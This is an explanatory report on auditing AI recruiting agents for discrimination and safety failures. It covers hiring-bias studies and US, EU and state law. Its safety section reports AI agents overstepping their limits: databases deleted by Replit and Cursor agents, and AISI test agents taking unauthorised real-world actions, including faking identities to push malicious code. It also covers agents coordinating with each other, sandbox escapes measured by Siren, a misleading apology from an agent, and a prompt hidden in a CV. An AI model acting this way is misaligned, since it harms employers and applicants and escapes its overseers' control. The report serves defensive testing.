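Very small groups are the hardest to audit. If five of 1,000 applicants are deaf and the agent rejects all five, the overall selection rate hardly changes. Even an agent that selected 30% of applicants, whether or not they were deaf, would reject all five about 17% of the time by chance. A paired test is more useful because the assessor can write as many applications from deaf candidates as the test needs.

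Some harm appears only when different employers' models are compared. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested how often every model in a set would reject the same candidate. Because the models had many biases in common, the proportion of people rejected by all of them ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. An applicant in the worst-affected group would gain little by applying to a company that used a different model.

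### What tests of hiring models have found

Four studies show how much the results depend on the models and the method:

| Study | Test | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan, 2024 | Matched 554 CVs, under different names, with 571 job descriptions | Three embedding models | Favoured White names in 85.1% of cases and female names in 11.1% |
| Karvonen and Marks, 2025 | Interview decisions with anti-bias instructions and realistic company details | Leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and several open ones | Gaps of up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black and female applicants |
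| Gao and colleagues, 2026 | 24,024 pairs per model, each application judged yes or no | Fourteen, released from 2023 to 2026 | 2.12 points in favour of White names for the 2023 model; later models showed no gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points |
| Morla and colleagues, 2026 | 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage | Four | Ratio below 0.8 in one of 34 combinations of model, field and prompt |

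The study by Wilson and Caliskan is now mainly of historical interest. It tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers and select the CVs closest to the job description. Some search tools work this way, but current agents reason about candidates differently. The 85.1% figure is the share of cases with a statistically significant preference, so it does not show how large the disadvantage was.

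Karvonen and Marks started with simple prompts, where instructions to avoid bias worked almost perfectly. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6–9 points, even with the instructions against bias still in the prompt. Asking models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer should therefore test with the exact instructions its agent will use, because results from a simpler prompt may not hold.

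Reading an agent's explanations can't replace comparing its decisions across groups. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the signal of the candidate's race or gender changed, and the model's reasoning never mentioned either.

The direction of bias has also changed. In the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White and male names, while no later model significantly favoured either. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap on race or gender. Morla and colleagues also found small differences against White men, whose names received the lowest average scores in four hiring conditions, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In the one combination that failed the four-fifths rule, a Sonnet model selected 50.0% of applications with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names.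 The test used only 24 invented profiles, so its results justify further investigation but should not be taken as an estimate of bias in a working system.

A preference in either direction is unfair to the people it disadvantages, but an assessor who looked only for bias against women or Black applicants would miss these results. The four studies also cover only race and gender, so they don't show whether an agent would treat the applicants over fifty fairly.

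### When people follow biased advice

Many agents recommend candidates and leave the choice to a recruiter. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested what happens when the recommendations are biased. They analysed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 people recruited online. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three. One CV was clearly unsuitable. The other four were similar in quality, two from White candidates and two from candidates of another race, so choosing three of them meant favouring one race.

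Without AI advice, people choosing candidates for high-status jobs favoured the White candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when simulated AI advice recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. More moderate bias, at levels the researchers had measured in real models, moved the figure to 75% or 25%, depending on its direction. Even some participants who thought the advice was poor changed their choices. Most participants were not experienced recruiters, who might resist more, but the effect was large enough that an employer cannot assume its recruiters will correct a biased ranking.

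When a recruiter and an AI agent both shape a shortlist, testing the agent alone misses the recruiter's part, and auditing only the final shortlist cannot separate the recruiter's bias from the agent's. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examines three parts of the process separately at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal: the candidates the AI recommended, the recruiters' assessments of those candidates, and the people recruiters added through their own searches. An employer that keeps the same three records can see where a difference between groups first appears.

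### How few tests cover whole tasks

No study described here tests an agent on a complete recruitment process, from search to follow-up, using matched candidates from different groups. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) reviewed 40 works on AI recruitment and found that none tested usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together. They warn that a score for the final output can hide failures at earlier steps.

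*AgentFairBench* aims to test agents, but each test is a single model call with no tools. Morla and colleagues also tried more agent-like prompts, which told the models to reason first, to imagine a debate between two reviewers, or to decide whether to request more information. These prompts did not consistently increase the differences between groups, but the test was too small to rule out an increase. In hiring, the main model's rate of requests for more information ranged from 8% to 17% across groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

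Other studies test agents on longer tasks, but they don't measure bias in how agents judge people. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) found that telling an agent to adopt a demographic persona could reduce its performance by up to 26.2%. The marketplace studies examine how agents choose products or businesses.

Gao and Jiang tested a multi-step hiring procedure but did not compare demographic groups. Their results still show why evidence from single answers may not apply to multi-step procedures. They compared a two-agent procedure with a single model call, adjusting the pass mark so that both let through a similar number of borderline applications. With GPT-5.5, the single call passed 43 applications in all three runs and the two agents passed 36, but only 24 applications were in both groups. Evidence that the single call was fair would therefore be little evidence about the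 applicants whom only the two agents let through.

Testing whole tasks takes more model calls than testing single answers. The two agents averaged about nine calls for each borderline decision, not counting any searching or follow-up. An employer could start with thousands of single-answer pairs to find the vacancies and groups with the largest gaps. It could then run a smaller number of matched candidates through the complete agent, including some cases where the first test found nothing, because that test would not detect bias in the search or follow-up.

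## Meeting duties against discrimination

A test may show that a recruiting agent shortlists fewer women than men. Whether the employer has broken the law also depends on why the difference arose and whether the requirements of the job justify it.

### Intentional discrimination and disparate impact

Three federal laws govern most hiring discrimination claims in the United States. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act protects disabled people. A claimant can argue that the employer discriminated intentionally or that one of its practices had a disparate impact.

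Intentional discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as age or race. A manager who tells the recruiting agent to prefer younger applicants discriminates intentionally. The claimant usually has to show that she belongs to a protected group, that she was qualified, that the employer rejected her, and either that similar applicants outside the group did better or that other circumstances suggest bias. The employer can then give a legitimate reason for the rejection, and the claimant can try to show that this reason is a pretext. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over.

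Intent is much harder to prove when the agent has learned a preference that nobody asked for. Under US case law, knowing that a policy harms a group does not prove that an employer intended the harm, so a paired test might not be enough to show intent. EU and UK law call this kind of claim direct discrimination and do not require proof of motive. An employer there could be liable if its agent ranked an applicant lower because of her ethnicity, even if no one wanted that result.

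Disparate impact arises when a neutral practice hits one group harder and the employer cannot justify it. Suppose the agent rejects everyone with an employment gap of more than a year, and this removes far more women than men. A Title VII claim would go through three stages:

1. The claimant identifies the practice and shows that it causes a significant difference between the groups, usually by comparing selection rates.
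2. The employer has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It might succeed if the post needs up-to-date clinical skills, but probably not for general office work.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused a less harmful alternative that would have met its needs, such as a short skills test.

Age claims are easier for employers to defend against, because they only have to show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. In the EU and UK, where the equivalent is indirect discrimination, the employer must show that the practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

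In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that applicants can challenge a discriminatory stage of selection even if the final results are balanced. Title VII also forbids employers to adjust test scores or pass marks by sex or race, so the employer would have to change the rule about gaps rather than give women extra points.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone has suffered discrimination. It classes AI systems as high-risk if their intended use is on a list in its Annex III, which includes recruiting staff and assessing people's creditworthiness. The main duties fall on the provider, which for the recruiting agent is normally the supplier, but the deployer has its own:

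| | Supplier of the agent | Employer or lender that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Manages risks throughout the agent's life and completes a conformity assessment before sale | Follows the instructions and monitors the agent in use |
| Data | Examines training and test data for possible bias | Makes sure that any data it controls is relevant and representative |
| Records | Writes technical documentation and builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs for at least six months |
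| People | Designs the agent so that a person can oversee it | Assigns competent staff to oversee it and tells applicants about its use |

A lender must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before it uses an agent to judge their creditworthiness, but a private employer generally does not have to do so before using one for recruitment. Breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

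The duties do not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744, the part of the digital omnibus that concerns AI, moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is now 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, explains that technical standards were not ready and that countries were still setting up their authorities. The Commission had proposed linking the new dates to the readiness of the standards, but the final text sets fixed dates.

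Some agents may stay outside the rules even after the deadline. A supplier that lawfully puts a system on the market before then can keep selling it as long as the design does not change, which CMS describes as a valuable opportunity to gain time. A recruiting agent that an employer buys in 2028 may therefore never have gone through a conformity assessment. A supplier that replaces the underlying model every few months would probably struggle to argue that the design was unchanged, but an employer should still ask whether its supplier intends to rely on the exception.

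### When an agent platform counts as high-risk

Many employers will build a recruiting agent on a general platform that can also handle invoices or customer complaints. The platform's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May. DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as creating, in effect, a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk uses unless the supplier has clearly excluded them.

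According to Paul, Weiss (2026), a supplier's exclusion of recruitment uses has to be consistent across technical documents, marketing materials and contracts. A clause in the terms of service that prohibits using the platform for recruitment would therefore not be enough if the supplier's website showed it screening CVs.

An employer that builds its own agent may take on the provider's duties. In an example from CMS, a company remains a deployer if its recruiters use Microsoft's Copilot to summarise or translate CVs but assess every candidate themselves. If the company uses Copilot Studio to build an agent that scores, ranks and shortlists candidates, it may become the provider of a high-risk system.

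Ranking applicants usually counts as high-risk because the Act's main exemption never covers systems that profile people. That exemption, in Article 6(3), applies to a system in a listed use if it poses no significant risk and does only limited work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for someone else's assessment. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate aspects of a person, such as likely performance at work, and an agent can hardly rank applicants on merit without doing so.

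Software that only arranges CVs in a searchable database can be exempt. CMS also gives sorting applications before a human evaluates them as an example, but that seems to qualify only if the software sorts them by something like vacancy or date. A supplier that relies on the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system.

Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, notes that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human makes that decision. Scheduling interviews might be exempt on its own, but Paul, Weiss report that the draft treats an agentic system as a whole. Because the recruiting agent also ranks candidates, its scheduling would fall under the high-risk rules too. The Commission could still change this in the final version.

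### Whether a supplier can be liable in the United States

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's recruitment software. None of them hired him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, meaning someone who acts on its behalf. Judge Rita Lin held that a software supplier can be an agent if employers have delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had plausibly alleged this because he claimed that Workday's software recommended some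 candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria mechanically. By contrast, a spreadsheet maker would not be liable if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40.

The judge was also concerned that if suppliers could not be liable, nobody would be liable for some intentional discrimination. She gave the hypothetical example of a supplier that designed its tool, without employers' knowledge, to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. However, she dismissed Mobley's own claim of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate.

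In May 2025 the judge in the Workday case provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, after Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. On 22 June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Workday could be directly liable for what it did from its California headquarters, whether or not its customers were liable and wherever the applicants lived. The judge also let a claimant argue that the software screens people out based on signs of illness, such as medical leave. The recruiting agent could likewise screen out the applicant who mentioned cancer treatment to explain an employment gap.

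The latest ruling came in July 2026, when the judge refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether the age law lets job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have held that the law does not allow such claims, so the nationwide age claim could still fail on a later appeal. No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated. Workday denies that it did and says its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

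The agency theory is weak on the question of control. A legal agent normally acts under the control of the party it works for, but an employer can't inspect or direct the rules inside a supplier's software. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that the employer can still reconfigure the software, audit the results, override a decision or end the contract, so it keeps the right to control the supplier even if it rarely uses that right. This is a reasonable reading of agency law, but no appeals court has applied it to hiring software in the Mobley case.

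Tools that only recommend candidates are harder to classify. Chang would treat the supplier as an agent if recruiters almost always follow the recommendations, and suggests that claimants cite advertised savings in screening time as evidence. LinkedIn advertises similar savings for its Hiring Assistant.

A supplier of AI recruiting agents may face more legal risk than Workday did in 2024. Judge Lin rejected a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that Workday found candidates for employers. An AI agent that searches the web for candidates does this. If an employer downloads an open model and runs it itself, the model's developer would be much harder to sue as the employer's legal agent, because the employer has not delegated anything to the developer.

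### State and city rules as federal enforcement retreats

Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from disparate-impact cases. In January 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment discrimination laws, removed its guidance on AI in hiring. In April, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In December, the Department of Justice repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal funds.

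None of this changed Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute, so applicants can still sue. The EEOC had also done little AI enforcement before this. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the agency had never brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, although it filed a brief supporting Mobley. It did sue iTutorGroup, but over software that applied a fixed age limit. Still, applicants have lost possible help from an agency with the power to investigate, which makes state and city rules more important.

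| | New York City | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Enforcement began in July 2023 | October 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties | Independent bias audit in the year before use, published summary, notice to candidates | No unlawful discrimination through automated systems; four years of records | Notice, explanation of adverse decisions, human review on request |
| Bias testing | Compulsory, for sex and race or ethnicity | Optional, but relevant as evidence | Not compulsory |
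| Enforcement | City consumer protection department | State civil rights agency and private claims | State attorney general only |

New York City's law has produced few published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with an unfavourable audit result may have an incentive to decide that the law doesn't apply.

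The city's reviews were not thorough. The New York State Comptroller's 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, re-examined 32 companies that the city had reviewed and found at least 17 possible cases of non-compliance, where the city had found one.

California's regulations apply existing employment law to automated decisions. Their definition of an employer's agent includes anyone who carries out a function the employer traditionally performed, including through an automated system. This supports the theory in Mobley. But Chang probably overstates that support by calling the regulations independent confirmation, since California adopted them after Judge Lin's ruling.

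In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which had never taken effect, with a narrower law, SB 26-189. The 2024 act would have required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination and to assess their high-risk systems every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes the new law as applying when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions, such as those about jobs.

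The new law also limits suppliers' liability to uses they intended, marketed or agreed to by contract, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. An employer that used a general office agent for recruiting without the supplier's agreement could therefore bear the liability alone. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, but the attorney general may not be able to collect them for some time. The AI company xAI has challenged the law, and LawFuel reports that a court has stayed enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law. xAI does not have to file that request until the state finishes writing its rules.

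### Audits before use or claims afterwards

An audit can stop a biased agent before it rejects anyone, and it doesn't depend on a rejected applicant suspecting that something went wrong. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that there have been few lawsuits over AI job screening tools, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing that employers use them.

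But a duty to audit can achieve little if it is narrow and poorly enforced. New York City does not require a test for age or disability bias, so an agent could pass the audit while marking down everyone over fifty. The employer chooses and usually pays the auditor, and the law does not require it to stop using a tool that does badly in the audit. An annual audit can also be out of date within weeks if the supplier changes the model.

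Discrimination claims are much broader. They can cover age and disability as well as race and sex, and they apply to practices legislators did not anticipate. A court can also examine whether the job justifies a requirement. Employers have to consider the risk of a claim even if no inspector ever visits them.

The Mobley case shows how slow this can be, since nearly four years of litigation have produced no finding on whether the software is biased. It also shows how hard it is to get evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data confidential, because its lawyers had selected the data and the purpose was to give legal advice. Workday's public statements that it tests for bias did not oblige it to disclose the results. Workday also did not have to hand over applicant data held by its customers, although some of them had told the claimants to ask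 Workday for it.

*California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) advises companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays confidential. This is sensible advice for a company that expects to be sued, but it also means the threat of claims encourages employers to test their agents and then hide what they find.

California's approach deals with part of this problem. An employer does not have to test, but a court can consider whether it did, how good the tests were and how it responded to the results. An employer that wants to rely on its testing will presumably have to disclose it. Employers must also keep records for four years, which preserves evidence for claimants. This seems better than a compulsory audit that nobody checks, but it still relies on someone bringing a claim. A regulator with the power to inspect those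 records could act before anyone brought a claim.

### Many small steps

Rules on automated hiring tend to assume a tool that gives each applicant a score or recommendation. New York City's law covers only such tools, and the city's guidance excludes software that only finds or contacts people who have not yet applied. The recruiting agent's choice of search terms would therefore need no audit, nor would its decision to send one candidate a second reminder, although that reminder could determine who turns up for an interview.

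Rules based on an agent's influence on the outcome fit better. The EU's draft guidance calls for assessing the whole agent, and Colorado's test of material influence could cover a step that produces no score. But it may be hard to tell which steps are material. For example, an agent might offer one candidate five interview times and another only one. If the second candidate withdraws, the agent may have decided the result without evaluating her.

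Disparate-impact claims are difficult for a different reason. The claimant must identify the practice that caused the disparity, but an agent may search differently for every vacancy, and the disparity may have built up over several stages. Title VII partly solves this problem by providing that a court may treat the whole decision-making process as one practice if the claimant shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

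Judge Lin has taken a similarly broad view in the Mobley case. In 2024 she accepted that Workday's tools could have a common discriminatory component even though they varied between employers. A later order defined the group of claimants by a shared policy of using Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". A claimant could likewise describe an employer's use of a recruiting agent as a single practice. The employer might reply that the agent's search for an engineer had little in common with its search for a receptionist. It is unclear which argument would win at trial.

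If the employer cannot reconstruct what the agent did, the claimant will find it easier to show that the steps are inseparable, and the employer may then have to justify the whole process. A log of each step would let the employer correct only the step at fault.

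## Testing an agent for safety failures

A log of each step is also the main evidence in a safety test, because an agent can do damage while producing a result that looks fine. The recruiting agent might report that it has booked every interview, while the log shows that it cleared a manager's other appointments to make room. To find such failures, an assessor first has to know which kinds to provoke.

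### Four kinds of failure

| Kind of failure | What the recruiting agent might do | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Takes two applicants with the same name for one and deletes a record | Ordinary tasks with untidy data |
| Action beyond authority | Sends a job offer when it may only draft one | Tasks it cannot finish within its permissions |
| Manipulation by others | Obeys a hidden line in a CV and withdraws rival applications | Hostile text in files, web pages and messages |
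| Pursuit of an unintended goal | Clears a backlog by rejecting everyone still waiting | Targets that a shortcut would meet |

An honest error stays within the agent's permissions, unlike an action beyond its authority. An agent pursuing an unintended goal is the hardest failure to spot, because the agent meets its target but defeats the target's purpose. After the mass rejection, the backlog is zero, so a check on that number would record a success. Manipulation can also lead to the theft of personal data, which a privacy test covers. A safety test covers other damage, such as deletions, payments and messages in the employer's name.

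A better model will not necessarily reduce all four. It will probably make fewer errors, but O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) point out in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that more capable models are also better at escaping a restricted environment and can do more once outside. Both researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Some failures are easy to miss because the agent does nothing obviously harmful. *AgentDoG* counts it as a failure when an agent doesn't act when action is necessary, or completes a task so inefficiently that it wastes time or money. For example, a recruiting agent has failed if it never passes on an applicant's request for a step-free interview room, even though its log contains no forbidden action.

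### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database during a freeze on changes, on the ninth day of a project by the software investor Jason Lemkin, Tom's Hardware reported. Earlier in the project, Lemkin had found false or half-true statements in an apology the agent wrote. Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Fortune (2025) reported that the company then began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its system for undoing changes and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

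The nine-second deletion in Cursor happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it had a problem with its login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, guessing that this would affect only the test copy (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The founder described 30 hours of disruption and at first believed he had lost three months of reservations.

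In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine, which covered everything in the customer's account. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. The backups seemed to be gone too, but Railway had kept separate disaster copies and restored the data within 30 minutes of speaking to the founder. It has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

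In the PocketOS deletion, the agent made a mistake about what the command would delete and also exceeded its authority, since nobody had asked it to delete anything. Both companies recovered their data, so neither incident would appear in a list of permanent losses. An assessor should still treat both as serious, because an employer without recoverable copies could have lost everything in the same way.

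### Incidents during laboratory tests

In the best-documented case of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of those runs, directed at real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it, but a human reviewer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

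Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the agents had not broken out of the test environment. They were trying to solve the challenge rather than pursue a goal of their own, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone or warned them not to. Mistakes in some prompts made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means, which may have pushed the agents towards other routes. But some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed, so the mistakes can't be the whole explanation.

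On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic then carried out a review, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The review missed a fourth case, which the company disclosed in September. In all four, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for closer review, which found no further case of similar or worse severity.

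These incidents are relevant to recruitment because the agents went beyond their authority in order to finish a task. A recruiting agent given an urgent post to fill could do the same with whatever access it has. However, the incidents happened in cybersecurity challenges, which most employers will never run, and the models lacked some of the safeguards of the public versions.

### Failures among several agents

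AISI also found that agents in separate runs had affected each other. One left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. Nobody had connected the agents, so a diagram of the system would have shown no link between them.

Recruiting agents could influence each other through an ordinary notes field. Suppose one agent writes "reference check waived" in the notes for a vacancy, referring only to one internal candidate. The next agent reads the note and skips the check for every candidate. This failure occurs even though the note was true and the second agent followed the information it had.

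Agents can also fail together even when each follows its own rules correctly. A screening agent might send any application that lacks an interview date back to the scheduler, while the scheduler sends any application that lacks a final score back to the screening agent. An application missing both would then go back and forth until the vacancy closed. Or a supervising agent might approve a batch of rejections as already checked by the screening agent, when the screening agent leaves all checking to the supervisor.

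*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), an update by the same Shanghai laboratory, adds categories for some of these risks, including memory that carries contaminated material from one session to the next and confusion about who sent an instruction.

Small failure rates add up across agents, as they do across messages. If five agents each succeed in 99% of runs and their failures are independent, all five will succeed in only about 95% of runs. Coordination failures add to these. An assessor can test for them by planting one mistake, such as a wrong qualification date in the screening agent's output, and counting how many later agents repeat it before one corrects it or asks a person.

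### Running a safety test

The assessor should first list the worst outcomes the agent could cause, whatever its instructions allow. PocketOS would have had little reason to list the loss of its live database, because the agent was working on a test copy. The assessor therefore has to start from every password and token the agent could find, including any in old files, and what each one gives access to. For the recruiting agent, the list might include deleting the applicant database, rejecting everyone, making an unauthorised job offer and spending the year's advertising budget.

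The assessor next needs a test environment that resembles the employer's own but cannot affect anyone outside it. It should have invented applicants, a mailbox that captures outgoing messages, copies of the websites the agent uses and credentials that give no access to real systems. Before the first run, the assessor should check from inside the environment that no outside system responds, since Anthropic's evaluators believed that theirs had no internet connection. A second barrier helps if the first one fails. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (Yang, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, Anthropic's researchers placed their deliberately weak test environments inside a stronger one.

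Someone also has to monitor the agents during testing. In the AISI case, the agents began their unauthorised activity on 25 July, but general security monitoring did not flag it until 28 July. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. It is now introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test.

The agent should carry out whole tasks many times, with its real instructions. Some of the tasks should be impossible, such as booking an interview this week when the manager has no free time. These show whether the agent reports the problem, as it should, or deletes someone's appointment instead. But the assessor has to plan them. A separate AISI account of models that cheat in tests describes an evaluation that was impossible only because of a configuration mistake. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, but it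 set off a security alert.

To score a run, the assessor compares the database, mailbox and calendar before and after it and reads every tool call. The agent's own report isn't enough, as Lemkin's experience shows. In *AgentDoG*, one unsafe step makes the whole run unsafe, even if the final answer looks harmless. Attempts should count as well as completed actions. If the recruiting agent tries to send an unauthorised offer, the run should be scored as a failure even if the mail server is down and the offer never goes out.

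Automated scoring can miss failures, so the assessor should first test it on runs with known failures. AISI checked its cheating monitor against examples that people had identified, but AISI still treats the monitor's counts as minimums.

The last step is to weight the failures by severity and reversibility. Suppose the employer gives 1 point to a mistake that staff can correct in minutes, 100 to a batch of wrongly sent rejections and 10,000 to the permanent loss of the applicant database. One version of the agent books the wrong interview time in 12 of 300 runs. A second version does so in only three runs but destroys the database in another. The second version fails less often, but its failures total 10,003 points, compared with 12 for the first.

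The points are a matter of judgement, and the employer should set them before seeing any results. It should also test whether a supposedly reversible action can be undone, by deleting the test database and timing how long staff take to restore it.

### From harmful requests to whole runs

Earlier benchmarks concentrated on harmful requests. AgentHarm, from 2024, contains 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment, and measures whether an agent refuses them. Leading models of the time carried out many of the tasks even when no one tried to bypass their safeguards. The benchmark could help an employer predict how an agent would respond to a dishonest recruiter's orders. OS-Harm, from 2025, has 150 tasks on a simulated desktop computer, divided equally between misuse by the user, prompt injection and harmful behaviour by the model itself. Only the last third covers failures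 that involve neither a hostile user nor an attacker.

Newer collections contain records of whole runs. ATBench, described in *AgentDoG 1.5*, has 1,000 runs averaging about nine turns each. The researchers labelled 497 of them unsafe. They chose this mix to test whether monitoring software can tell safe runs from unsafe ones, so the proportion is not a failure rate. Two further sets of 500 runs cover OpenClaw and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where the risks include bypassed approvals and destructive changes to files.

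Anthropic's Siren test, published in November 2026, measures how agents behave when they can get out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. O'Rahilly and Kaviani gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something useful outside, such as a file or a password. They sometimes stressed urgency in the instructions, but never told the model to leave the sandbox or gave it permission to use what was outside. Yang reports that the test has 26 kinds of sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, and that the models ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's commercial products.

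The results depend heavily on what the researchers counted:

- **Reaching outside, or trying to:** 21–32% of scenarios for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models.
- **Using credentials or files from outside:** 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, the figures Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, covers.
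- **Using outside resources without reasonable authorisation:** 0.6–1.6% for the newest models, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large, but the newest models still tested whether they could get past a boundary in at least a fifth of cases. An employer should ask which of these two rates a supplier's safety figure measures. Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better, although training on boundaries may have helped. Without a known cause, an employer has no good reason to assume that the next model will keep the improvement.

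The figures also come from scenarios designed to tempt the model, so they do not predict how often an agent would do this at work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. These actions were aimed at completing the user's task, not at any independent goal. That rate is far below the 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, partly because such temptations are rare in ordinary work. The two figures also use different units, and an agent may produce dozens of responses in one task.

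Models tried to reach outside the sandbox 68–96% less often when their instructions described it and its rules and told them to stop and report if they lacked permission. This is another reason to test the recruiting agent with its exact instructions.

### What 300 clean runs allow

Suppose the recruiting agent completes 300 test runs without a safety failure. As with clean messages in a privacy test, this still allows a failure rate of about 1% at 95% confidence. The limit for other numbers of runs comes from the chance of *n* clean runs, which is (1 − *p*)^*n* if the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

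*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

An agent that fails in 1% of runs would still produce 300 clean runs about one time in twenty.

| Clean runs | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Failures that rate would cause in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

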